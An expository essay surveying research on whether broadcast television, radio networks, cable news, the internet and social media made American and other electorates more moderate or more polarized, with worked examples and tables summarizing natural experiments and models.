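Each additional year of television brought a county's representative about 0.0055 points closer to the average. On a scale from roughly −1 to 1, this is a small change, but over twenty years it would come to 0.11 points, about one standard deviation of the measure. Most counties got television within about ten years of each other, so the twenty-year figure assumes the effect kept growing at the same rate. The result held in data that excluded the South, where the parties were unlike those elsewhere.

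Campante and Hojman consider two explanations:

- **The ideology effect.** People who watch the same few programs come to hold more similar views, and politicians follow their voters toward the center.
- **The motivation effect.** Television interests people who had ignored politics. Since these people are more likely to be moderates, candidates move toward the center to win their votes, even if nobody has changed their mind.

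The study uses turnout to distinguish these two possibilities. If television brings new moderates to the polls, turnout should rise. If voters' views converge and the parties become harder to tell apart, some people will stop voting and turnout should fall.

Turnout fell by about 0.14 percentage points for each year of television, so Campante and Hojman conclude that the ideology effect was stronger. In the draft, though, the fall nearly disappears after they adjust for changes in population, race, urbanization and schooling. Average turnout is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Differences between rich and poor counties are more informative:

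| Counties, by family income | Change in representative's distance from the average, per year of television | Change in turnout, per year of television (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | −0.002 | +0.19 |
| Middle third | −0.005 | −0.12 |
| Richest third | −0.012 | −0.59 |

The estimates of −0.002 and −0.12 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Television seems to have raised turnout in the poorest counties, as Prior would expect. But representatives from the richest counties, where turnout fell, moderated most. If new voters had been the main cause of moderation, representatives should have moderated most where turnout rose.

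The motivation effect also depends on the electoral system. In the model, an influx of moderate voters pulls candidates toward the center in winner-take-all elections but pushes parties apart under proportional representation. So even if the explanation is right for the United States, it may not apply to much of Europe.

All of these results concern politicians' positions. Campante and Hojman did not measure citizens' views. They infer that citizens' views converged, based on how politicians' positions and turnout changed together. That inference fails if television reduced turnout for some other reason. The economist Matthew Gentzkow had already proposed that people gave up newspapers for television entertainment and learned less about local candidates.

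### Network radio

Campante and Hojman also looked at radio between 1932 and 1941, when many stations were joining NBC and CBS. Early local stations had varied a lot. In Chicago, for example, some catered to particular ethnic groups. Stations that joined a network carried largely the same programs as its other stations. If shared programs make politics more moderate, network stations should have had a stronger moderating effect than independent ones.

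Counties with more exposure to network stations did have less extreme representatives, while the estimated difference for exposure to independent stations was close to zero. The 2010 draft treats this as a sign that network programs made people's views more alike, but warns that it is only a correlation. The networks did not choose their stations at random, and no freeze in the period created a natural experiment. The estimate for independent stations is also so imprecise that their effect could have been as large as the networks'.

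Turnout was higher where people were more exposed to radio of either kind. In the published version, Campante and Hojman say this is consistent with the motivation effect. Radio may have made politics more moderate mainly by bringing in new voters, and television mainly by changing what people thought, but neither claim about voters rests on direct evidence.

### Less local news

Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2020), in *Media Competition and News Diets*, used the same freeze to study how television affected local newspapers. They collected data on the circulation, prices and advertising of nearly 2,000 American dailies between 1944 and 1964, and read sample issues of 102 papers.

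When television arrived, newspaper circulation fell by 3.1 percent. Newspapers published 6.6 percent fewer stories overall and 10.1 percent fewer original local stories, while national news from the wire services hardly changed. Television stations rarely produced much local news in these years because it cost too much. People in different towns therefore got more of their news from the same national sources and less from local ones.

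Voters also became less likely to split their tickets, choosing one party for president and the other for Congress. Angelucci and colleagues attribute this to the loss of local news. Voters who know nothing about the local candidates can judge them by little except their party. The change that made news more alike across the country therefore also aligned people's votes more closely with party, a form of sorting. Broadcast television may have both made representatives more moderate and made voting more partisan.

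Canada offers a way to separate the effect of television itself from the effect of what it broadcast. Television began there in September 1952, and until 1958 the government allowed only one station in each area. Some areas got the public broadcaster, which carried national news, while others got a private station, which carried more than twice as much local information because local news was cheap to make. Both kinds of station showed about the same amount of entertainment.

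Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, found that television lowered turnout only in districts with public stations. Members of Parliament from districts with private stations talked more about their own communities and were more willing to vote against their party. Bühler and Dickens attribute these differences to local news, since the medium and the amount of entertainment were the same in both.

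They also found that polarization of the vote fell slightly, and by the same amount in both kinds of district. This weakens Campante and Hojman's interpretation of turnout. In Canada's private-television districts, polarization fell and turnout did not, so the two need not move together. The fall in American turnout may have come from the loss of local news, in which case it is not evidence that Americans' opinions had converged.

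### Did viewers' own opinions converge?

In 1980 the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues proposed that television had a "mainstreaming" effect. They expected people who would otherwise differ because of their income, education or politics to give more similar answers to survey questions if they watched a lot of television. Using American surveys, they reported that differences between social groups were often smaller among heavy viewers than among light ones. In later work they found that heavy viewers were also more likely to call themselves moderate, and that liberals and conservatives who watched a lot were closer together on many issues.

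These surveys questioned people only once, so heavy viewers may have differed from light viewers before they watched any television. The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalyzed the survey data behind Gerbner's broader claim that television shapes people's picture of the world. Gerbner's group had usually adjusted for age, sex or education one at a time. When Hirsch adjusted for several characteristics together, most of the relationship between viewing and attitudes disappeared. He also separated people who never watched television from light viewers, and found that the non-viewers were often more fearful and pessimistic, although the theory predicted the reverse.

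Gerbner's group replied that an average could conceal mainstreaming, because the shifts of left-wing and right-wing viewers toward each other would cancel out. This is correct, so Hirsch's overall results don't rule mainstreaming out. Hirsch objected that the theory could now explain almost any result, since its supporters could usually find some groups that were closer together among heavy viewers. To settle the matter, researchers would need opinion surveys from the years when television had reached some places but not others, but the General Social Survey began after nearly every American home had a set.

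Italy shows that television with a mass audience does not always favor moderate politics. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's private channels spread across the country, reaching some towns several years before others. They broadcast films, soap operas, sports and game shows, and for most of the decade had no news programs. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei used the gaps in early coverage to compare towns, and found that those that had received the channels early gave about one percentage point more of their vote to Berlusconi's new party in 1994. The effect lasted for five elections.

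Berlusconi was not yet a politician when the channels reached their early viewers, so these viewers can't have been responding to campaign propaganda. The effect came mainly from the very young and the elderly, who watched the most. The researchers found that people who had watched the channels as children did worse on reading and mathematics tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. They think this made these people more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist language. In later elections some of the same voters moved to the Five Star Movement, another populist party, so loyalty to Berlusconi probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

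Early American television was also mostly entertainment, but its viewers sat through network news as well, and the parties they could vote for were already fairly moderate.

### The Cronkite consensus

People who miss this period often associate it with Walter Cronkite, who anchored the *CBS Evening News* from 1962 to 1981. They think Americans agreed on the basic facts and disagreed within reasonable limits because they all watched the same news.

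The timing suggests that television was not the main cause of political moderation. The distance between the parties' average positions in the House of Representatives fell from the 1920s to the 1960s. Campante and Hojman note in their draft that the fall after the 1940s was quite important but small compared with the fall in the previous two decades. Fewer than 1 percent of American homes had television in 1948, and 32 percent had it in 1952. Network radio may have contributed to the earlier decline, but it can't have started that decline, which began before the networks existed.

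Several other causes are plausible. Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, the political scientists who compiled the House figures, connect polarization with immigration and income inequality, which were low in the middle of the century. The Second World War and the Cold War gave the parties common enemies. Each party was also unusually mixed. The Democrats included southern segregationists and northern liberals, and the Republicans had a liberal wing in the Northeast, so the parties' averages could be close even though members of the same party disagreed sharply. Campante and Hojman think television and radio probably amplified changes that had begun for other reasons, which fits the timing and the modest size of their estimates.

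Opinion polls also show that the public agreed much less than the newscasts suggested. On February 27, 1968, Cronkite told viewers that the Vietnam War was a stalemate and that the United States should negotiate. Matthews thinks the broadcast mattered because so many Americans shared the same sense of reality. But four months earlier, in October 1967, Gallup had found that 47 percent of Americans thought sending troops had been a mistake and 44 percent did not. By August 1968 the figures were 53 and 35 percent. Cronkite may have affected what politicians thought they could say about the war, but his audience had been divided over it for months before he took a side.

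Americans disagreed just as much about race. In 1961 groups of black and white activists, the Freedom Riders, rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, and white mobs in Alabama attacked them. Howard K. Smith, a CBS correspondent, sided with the riders on air. The head of CBS, William Paley, fired him for "editorializing". That year, Gallup found that 22 percent of Americans approved of what the riders were doing and 61 percent disapproved.

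A few years later, correspondents could say much the same things without losing their jobs. By then the networks had shown police in Birmingham, Alabama, using dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators. In October 1964 Gallup found that 58 percent of Americans approved of the new Civil Rights Act. Many white southerners remained opposed. In 1968 George Wallace, who had made his name defending segregation, won 13.5 percent of the national vote and five southern states.

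Communists and other radicals rarely appeared on the networks except as a threat, and during the 1950s the networks refused to employ many people whom anti-communist groups had accused of communist sympathies. The networks also seldom let Black Americans, about a tenth of the population, speak for themselves. Black Americans did have their own newspapers and a growing number of radio stations aimed at them, because these were much cheaper to run than a television network.

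Local stations could narrow the range further, since they decided which network programs to carry. WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, served an area where more than 40 percent of the people were black, and its managers supported segregation. In 1955, when NBC broadcast an interview with the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall, the station cut it off and blamed cable trouble. Local black leaders and the United Church of Christ challenged its license in 1964. The FCC renewed the license anyway, and a federal appeals court did not overturn the decision until 1969.

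## More channels and self-selection: cable television and the early internet

In 1969, when nearly all American viewers still depended on three networks, the internet pioneer Paul Baran worried about what would replace them. In a paper excerpted in Smithsonian magazine's *TV Will Tear Us Apart*, he noted that almost every ideological group, from student radicals to the far-right John Birch Society, had its own newspaper. He asked readers to imagine enough television channels to keep each group fully occupied. The groups might then live with "distinctly differing models of reality, without overlap", and he doubted that their members could still talk meaningfully to anyone else.

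Cable companies ran wires into people's homes, so they didn't need scarce broadcast frequencies and could keep adding channels. CNN began broadcasting news all day in 1980, and Fox News and MSNBC followed in 1996. By 2005 the average household received nearly a hundred channels, and fewer than 40 percent of the sets in use were tuned to the three network newscasts, down from 75 percent in the mid-1970s.

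Many people who left the network news wanted to avoid politics altogether, although Baran had expected people to choose channels that matched their politics.

### People who stop watching the news

Prior, in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), argues that viewers' tastes matter more when they have more choice. With cable, people who once watched the network news because nothing better was on can watch comedies all evening, and they learn less about politics. People who like news can watch it all day and learn more. This could explain why Americans' average knowledge of politics stayed about the same while the supply of political information grew enormously.

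To test the idea, Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly chosen Americans in 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again a year later. He asked them to rank their four favorite kinds of program from a list of ten. Only 5 percent put news first, and half neither ranked it nor said they disliked it. He tested political knowledge in both surveys so he could adjust for what people knew at the start.

How much people liked news made little difference to what they knew a year later if they had neither cable nor home internet access. Among people with both, those who liked news most scored about 27 percent higher than those who disliked it. The gap between the most and least educated was only about 9 percent.

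Voting followed a similar pattern:

| Attitude to news | Chance of voting without cable or home internet | Chance of voting with both |
|---|---|---|
| Among top three kinds of program (about a third of people) | 65% | 82% |
| Indifferent or disliked (just over half) | 69% | 64% |

These figures rely on people's own reports of whether they voted, which tend to overstate turnout. The evidence about turnout is also stronger for the internet than for cable alone. In older surveys from 1996 to 2000, which measured tastes much more crudely, Prior found that cable again widened the gap in knowledge but internet access did not.

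### A more polarized electorate with the same opinions

Prior thinks this can polarize elections even if nobody changes their mind. In *So much news, so few fans* (2007), he wrote that the danger was that entertainment fans would stop voting, not that they would vote for more extreme candidates. They tend to be moderates, so when they stop voting, strong partisans make up a larger share of the vote.

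Suppose that out of 100 citizens, 20 partisans are at −2 on a left-right scale, 60 moderates are at 0 and 20 partisans are at +2. The variance of their views is 1.6. At first, 80 percent of the partisans and 60 percent of the moderates vote, so the voters are 32 partisans and 36 moderates, with a variance of 1.9. After cable arrives, turnout rises to 90 percent among partisans and falls to 30 percent among moderates. The voters are then 36 partisans and 18 moderates, and their variance is 2.7, although the variance among all citizens is still 1.6.

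This is the reverse of the motivation effect that Campante and Hojman considered for broadcast television. It fits the period up to the mid-1990s fairly well, because politicians were moving apart while surveys found little polarization in the public as a whole.

This explanation fits later years less well. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest share in more than a century, but politics did not become more moderate. Young and colleagues also found that Americans' policy views moved apart after 2008, in surveys that included people who don't vote. So the loss of moderate voters can't be the whole explanation, and some people must have changed their views.

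### Choosing whom to talk to

Like television viewers, internet users could choose among many more options than before. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, warned that this might produce "cyberbalkans" instead of a global village. They assumed that people can keep up with only a limited number of contacts, however many are available. Someone in a small town has to deal with whoever is there, but once distance no longer matters, the same person can limit their contacts to people who share an interest, a profession or an ideology.

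They illustrated this with an example of twelve people of three types. When people can reach only their neighbors, they form small mixed groups. When they can reach everyone and prefer their own type, each type forms a separate group. Between the first case and the second, the average similarity between what any two people know falls from 0.77 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stress that the result depends on what people want, and that the same technology can bring different groups together if people prefer variety. *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?*, by Rosenblat and Mobius, showed that cheaper communication can reduce the separation between individuals while increasing the separation between groups.

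### Why outlets specialize

The program-choice model in the previous section explains why additional channels eventually serve the tastes of smaller audiences. Economists have since worked out how this might change the content of the news.

In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In their model, if all readers share a belief, every newspaper slants its stories toward it, and competition lowers the price without making the papers more accurate. If readers disagree, competing papers divide the readers between them and slant in opposite directions. The papers may slant more than their own readers would like, because two similar papers would have to compete on price. A reader who bought both could compare them and get a fairly accurate picture, but most readers would rather buy the one they agree with.

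*Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone is biased. In its model, outlets want only to make money, and readers want useful information. But outlets have limited reporters and airtime, so covering one aspect of a policy in depth means covering another less.

Perego and Yuksel's 2021 draft gives the example of a health care bill. Everyone would like to know whether the bill will improve the quality of care. Some people care more about whether it will increase the budget deficit, and others about how many more people it will cover. They don't all agree on whether these changes would be good. Leaving out a constant, the value of an outlet's coverage to a reader is:

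value = √x + √(1 − x) × cos(d)

Here x is the weight the outlet gives to the question everyone cares about, and d is the angle between the reader's other priorities and those of the outlet's target reader. An angle of 0° means identical priorities, 90° means unrelated ones and 180° means opposite ones.

| Reader's other priorities | Value of a generalist outlet (x = 0.9) | Value of a specialist outlet (x = 0.5) |
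|---|---|---|
| Same as the target reader's | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Unrelated | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | 0.63 | 0 |

A single outlet serving everyone does best by covering only the common question, so x is 1. As more outlets open, each keeps only the readers closest to its target and gains by specializing. With very many outlets, x falls to 0.5 and every reader finds an outlet that fits perfectly.

Each person is now better informed about what matters to them, and pays less. But people are learning about different things, so their opinions of the bill have less in common. The formulas in the draft imply that the average correlation between two people's opinions falls from 0.5 with one outlet to 0.25 with unlimited outlets.

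Perego and Yuksel also show that competition makes everyone worse off in any society of more than about 22 people. In a society that large, each person's vote has little influence on the outcome, and the other voters decide using information that reflects their own concerns. Even a bill that everyone would support if they knew all the facts becomes less likely to pass.

The result depends on how much outlets can cover. If they could report everything fully, they would all provide the same information and have no reason to specialize.

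In Jann and Schottmüller's *Manufactured Ignorance* (2025), outlets divide the public deliberately. Readers in the model start with no bias, and they value news partly because they learn from it what their neighbors think. Outlets make their reporting less informative so that readers can't as easily substitute one outlet for another, which lets the outlets charge more. Jann and Schottmüller suggest that rules limiting how much outlets can differ, such as fairness regulations, might improve the quality of news. The United States abolished its fairness doctrine in 1987, and openly partisan talk radio grew quickly afterward.

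### Fox News reaches some towns first

After October 1996, Fox News tried to get onto as many cable systems as it could, but many had no room for another channel. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) used this staggered roll-out as a natural experiment in *The Fox News Effect*, the main study of the channel's influence. They compared voting in 9,256 towns, only about 20 percent of which had Fox by November 2000. Once they adjusted for differences in population and in the size of the local cable systems, which towns had Fox seemed to be largely a matter of chance.

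Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. Republican candidates for the Senate also gained. Fox said little about most of those races, so viewers had probably moved toward the party in general. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The range is wide because nobody knew exactly how many people were watching.

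The Republican gain doesn't show that opinion diverged, because Fox might have brought voters closer together if it had mainly converted Democrats. Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Ladd (2014) matched 22,595 people in a survey from the 2000 campaign to their local cable systems. Access to Fox made Republicans and independents more likely to favor George W. Bush but had no clear effect on Democrats. This suggests that Fox widened the partisan gap by increasing Republicans' support for Bush.

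Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different accident, Fox's channel number. People flicking up through the channels are more likely to stop at low numbers, and Fox's number varied from place to place, often because cable companies gave it whichever slot was free. Where Fox had a lower number, people watched it more. Satellite subscribers in the same places did not, which suggests that people there were not unusually fond of Fox.

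They estimated that watching Fox for an additional 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points. The 2.5 minutes is an average over many households, most of which probably watched no more than before while a few watched much more, which helps explain why the effect seems large for so little television.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose news that suits their views, and their views shift toward the news they watch. According to the model, taking Fox off the air would have lowered the Republican presidential vote by 0.5 points in 2000, 3.6 points in 2004 and 6.3 points in 2008. In the model, cable news as a whole could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the actual increase over those years.

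The result for 2000 is close to DellaVigna and Kaplan's. The later figures are less certain because they depend on how the model combines small shifts over many years. They also require Fox to have persuaded many people who were not already Republicans, which is hard to reconcile with Hopkins and Ladd's finding for 2000. But Fox's audience grew a great deal after 2000, so it may have reached more persuadable people.

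### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a randomized trial to study the effect of a channel. They used television records to find people who regularly watched Fox and rarely watched CNN. Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that 92 percent of the recruits called themselves Republicans and 90 percent had voted in 2016. The recruits said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week.

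*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes the trial. Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 viewers and offered about 40 percent of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox in the evening for most of September 2020. Weekly quizzes checked that they did. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The others carried on as usual and answered the same surveys.

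That month, Fox concentrated on violent protests and linked Democrats to them, while CNN concentrated on the pandemic and Donald Trump's mistakes in handling it. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". This filtering resembles the specialization in Perego and Yuksel's model, except that each channel chose the facts that favored its side.

Three days after the payments stopped, the people who had watched CNN differed from the others on several questions. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they were:

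- 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States;
- 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding;
- 7 points more likely to support voting by mail.

They also thought less of Trump and were more likely to believe that Fox would hide his mistakes. But their trust in Biden did not rise, and they did not come to like CNN. They remained Republicans, and their views on policing, race and climate change hardly changed.

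In the published version, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla conclude that people learn from the other side's news if they see enough of it. Many psychologists would instead have expected committed viewers to reject CNN's reporting, or even to become more partisan. Two months later, though, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their former opinions. This suggests that some partisan beliefs need constant reinforcement, so a channel can have a large effect on its regular audience even if each month's effect wears off quickly.

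The trial paid Fox viewers to watch CNN but not the reverse, so it can't show whether CNN viewers would have responded to Fox in the same way. It also took place during an unusual campaign and included only people who were willing to switch channels for money.

### How many people watch only one side?

The effect of partisan channels on the whole country depends on how many people watch them and what else those people watch. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Prior thinks these channels reached only 10 or 15 percent of voters, most of whom were polarized before they started watching. In 2013 he wrote that there was still no firm evidence that partisan media were making ordinary Americans more partisan.

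Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, found an audience of similar size but different makeup. They linked records of what people watched to voter registration files and surveys. About 15 percent of Americans watched more than eight hours a month of Fox, CNN or MSNBC. More than half of these channels' viewers were weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party.

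Broockman and Kalla think these people started watching for the hosts, the drama or the visuals and then formed a habit. Dolan (2025) notes in *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought* that even independents tended to watch only one partisan channel and stay with it, and that few of these viewers watched much network news. If so, many people with moderate views regularly hear from one side and seldom from the other. They are probably easier to persuade than the committed Republicans in the CNN trial.

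Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson had found something similar in laboratory experiments. Partisan talk shows polarized people who had to watch them, especially those who would rather have watched something else, but the effect shrank when people could switch to entertainment. Cable may therefore have protected many persuadable people from partisan news by giving them other things to watch.

Hosseinmardi (2022) points out that research on echo chambers had concentrated on social media and left out television. In the study behind that article, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined billions of browsing and viewing records from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that 17 percent of Americans had a politically one-sided news diet on television, compared with about 4 percent online. These television viewers were also several times more likely than the online group to keep the same diet from month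 to month.

The programs have also moved apart. Eunji Kim, Yphtach Lelkes and Joshua McCrain used campaign donations to measure the political leanings of people who appeared on cable news from 2010 to 2020. Fox moved right and CNN and MSNBC moved left, mostly after 2016 and in the evening opinion shows. In *The Diminishing State of Shared Reality on US Television News* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared transcripts of cable and network news from 2012 onward. ABC, CBS and NBC still covered similar topics in similar language, but the three cable channels had grown more different from the networks and from each other.

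That paper also found that about 50 percent more Americans still relied mainly on network news than on cable. Broockman and Kalla, by contrast, found that more people watched at least eight hours of partisan television a month than watched national network news. The findings probably conflict because the researchers defined a viewer differently. Cable news runs all day and has some very heavy viewers, while a network newscast lasts half an hour.

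More network news viewers gave up television news altogether than switched to cable news, as Prior's theory would predict. All these figures leave out what people see from Fox online. Kim and Carlson (2026) found that Fox's posts on X favored its morning shows, while its YouTube channel favored its evening opinion shows, so two people who follow Fox on different platforms may see quite different things.

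### Did the early internet separate readers?

The internet offered far more choice than cable, so it could have separated liberals and conservatives more. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured this separation for the late 2000s. For each news site, they calculated the share of politically committed readers who were conservative. The average conservative used sites where this share was 60.6 percent, and the average liberal used sites where it was 53.1 percent. Their measure of segregation is the difference, 7.5 points, on a scale from 0 (both groups use the same sites equally) to 100 (they never use the same site).

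| Where people met news or other people | Segregation (points) |
|---|---|
| Network television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Coworkers | 16.8 |
| Family | 24.3 |

Most people got their online news from large sites such as Yahoo News and CNN, which attracted readers of all kinds. Even visitors to extreme sites usually visited moderate ones too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Don't Blame the Internet for Political Polarization* used these results to argue that people were more likely to live in an echo chamber offline than online.

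The table measures how politically mixed audiences are, not how much a source influences them. Fox and CNN had fairly mixed audiences by this measure, yet Fox still changed votes. The figures are also out of date. *Partisan Selective Exposure in Online News Consumption* tracked Americans' browsing during the 2016 campaign and found two to three times as much partisan isolation as earlier studies. If those studies averaged around 7.5 points, online news audiences had become about as politically segregated as coworkers. The paper also found that reading sources that favored their own side did not change how people rated the candidates.

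### The oldest and least connected Americans

Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) tested the internet's effect on polarization by comparing groups that used it to different degrees. Their index of polarization combined nine measures from American election surveys, including affective polarization, straight-ticket voting and the sorting of liberals and conservatives into parties. If the internet were the main cause, polarization should have grown fastest among the young, who used it most.

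Polarization grew fastest among the old, with the overall index and eight of the nine separate measures rising more for people over 65 than for people aged 18 to 39. Fewer than one in five of the older group used social media in 2012, compared with a large majority of the younger group. The result was similar when the researchers used age, education, race and other characteristics to predict who was likely to be online. They concluded that the internet could explain only a small share of the recent growth in polarization.

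*The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017) found that broadband access polarized people. To lay broadband cables, companies needed permission to use land beside roads and under streets, and some states made this permission much harder and more expensive to get than others did. Lelkes and colleagues used these rules as an instrumental variable for broadband access and combined them with large surveys from 2004 to 2008. Where the rules made broadband easier to get, partisans were more hostile toward the other side. They also visited more partisan websites, which is a plausible reason for the hostility.

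The finding is less certain than the large surveys make it seem, because there are only fifty states to compare, and those with light regulation may have differed politically in other ways.

Even if it is right, the two results are compatible. Lelkes and colleagues asked whether broadband had an effect, while Boxell and colleagues asked whether the internet could explain most of the trend. Suppose the internet adds 2 points of polarization to everyone who uses it, and other causes affect the old more than the young:

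| | Under 40 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Share using the internet | 80% | 20% |
| Polarization from the internet (points) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Polarization from other causes (points) | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Total increase (points) | 3.6 | 6.4 |

In this example, the internet polarizes everyone who uses it, but polarization still grows fastest among those who use it least. If the two groups are the same size, the internet accounts for a fifth of the total increase in polarization. Cable news is an obvious candidate for one of the other causes, because its audience is much older than the population as a whole.

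The internet may also have affected people who never went online. A retired viewer without a computer could hear a story on Fox that had started on a partisan website, or vote for a candidate who had raised money online. Boxell and colleagues' comparison would count any change in that viewer's opinions as evidence against the internet's influence.

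## Social media: whom people meet, and what happens when they leave

Readers of the early web chose which sites to visit. Users of Facebook (2004) and Twitter (2006) mostly chose people to follow, then saw whatever those people posted. They might see mostly opinions they agreed with, or they might also see ones they didn't, such as a cousin's angry views on immigration.

Some researchers expect social media to increase polarization mainly because people never meet their opponents and so become more extreme. Others expect the same result mainly because people do meet their opponents and become more hostile toward them.

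### The filter bubble

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who could choose exactly what to read would see only ideas they already held, and that like-minded groups would then talk each other into more extreme positions. Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* that companies such as Facebook and Google were making this choice for their users. He had noticed that his conservative friends no longer appeared in his Facebook feed. As the Breakthrough Institute points out, Facebook had stopped showing their posts because he rarely clicked on them, so his own choices had helped create the bubble.

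The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause had a simple model of how such bubbles might form. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), asked when a group that keeps talking will end up in agreement, in two camps or in many fragments. In their "bounded confidence" model, people listen only to views fairly close to their own. Everyone updates at the same time by the same rule:

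new opinion = average of all opinions within a fixed tolerance of one's own (including one's own)

Suppose six people start at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, with a tolerance of 3. The nearest people on opposite sides, at 3 and 7, are 4 points apart, so neither side listens to the other. After one round, three people are at 2 and three are at 8, and nobody moves again.

With a tolerance of 4, the people at 3 and 7 can just hear each other:

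| Round | Started at 1 or 2 | Started at 3 | Started at 7 | Started at 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.75 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 3.50 | 6.50 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.71 | 6.29 | 7.22 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.11 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The people who started at 1 and 2 hear nobody from the other side until the fourth round. They reach agreement because someone near them listens to someone further away. If a feed hid the people at 3 and 7 from each other, the group would split into camps at 2 and 8 even with a tolerance of 4, a small example of what Pariser feared.

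A few open-minded people can also be enough to bring the whole group to agreement. If the people at 3 and 7 have a tolerance of 5 and the other four have a tolerance of 3, all six end up at 5. If everyone had the average tolerance, 3.67, they would end up in two camps.

Krause (2022), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describes a version in which people hold opinions on several issues, and the distance between two people depends on all the issues together. Two people who nearly agree about taxes might then ignore each other's views on taxes because they disagree strongly about abortion.

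People in this model only average their opinions with those of others, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. In the example with two camps, the total variance falls from 9.67 to 9. The model can therefore explain how people gather into camps but not how groups radicalize, which was half of Sunstein's worry. It also assumes that people ignore those whose opinions are too far from their own, when in practice they may dislike them and move in the opposite direction. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) presents a model that includes such feelings, in which a population polarizes if people's dislike of the other side is stronger than their liking for their own.

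### How contact with distant people could divide a country

Petter Törnberg, a social scientist, rejects the echo chamber as an explanation for political polarization. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), he compares the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and then fight.

He argues that a Republican in Mississippi may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Republican in Texas. People who live in the same place argue about politics but share much else, so the country's disagreements don't all follow party lines. Online, he says, the Mississippi Republican spends more time with Republicans from across the country and comes to share their views on questions that used to have nothing to do with party.

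An invented example shows how this could work. On a question scored from 0 to 10, suppose the typical Republican is at 8 in Mississippi and 4 in Texas, and the typical Democrat is at 6 in Mississippi and 2 in Texas. Then they all go online, talk to members of their own party in the other state, and meet halfway. Both Republicans end up at 6 and both Democrats at 4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
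| Total variance | 5 | 1 |
| Gap between the parties | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the variance that lies between the parties | 20% | 100% |

*How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022) describes a computer simulation in which the population polarizes even when each conversation brings two people closer. Everyone compromises with somebody and opinions end up much closer together, but the only disagreement left is between Republicans and Democrats. If the same thing happens on many other questions, people from opposite parties will have nothing in common.

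A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that it has happened. There is some real-world evidence for the link between sorting and hostility. The political scientist Lilliana Mason (2015) found that as Americans' ideologies lined up with their parties, their hostility grew more than the extremity of their opinions did.

*The Rise of Affective Polarization* uses American data from 1952 to 2020 to examine which kind of sorting matters. People's attitudes have increasingly lined up with their party, which can explain between 53 and 63 percent of the growth in affective polarization since 1980. Demographic sorting can explain at most 2.5 percent, because demographic traits line up with party only slightly more than they used to. This supports only part of Törnberg's account, since he expects social media to draw more of people's identities into the party divide. Sorting by attitude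 has been increasing since 1972, so social media could have sped it up but did not start it.

### Paying people to follow their opponents

If echo chambers cause polarization, people who hear more from the other side should become more moderate. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this on Twitter. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side.

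Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans was larger among those who paid more attention, reaching 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every question about the tweets. These larger figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers in effect attributed the same average shift to fewer and fewer people. The figure of 0.60 is right only if the tweets had no effect on Republicans who missed a question.

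The researchers can't say why Republicans reacted as they did. The messages came from prominent people, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters, so the Republicans may have been reacting against elites. They may also have been reacting to seeing more political content of any kind.

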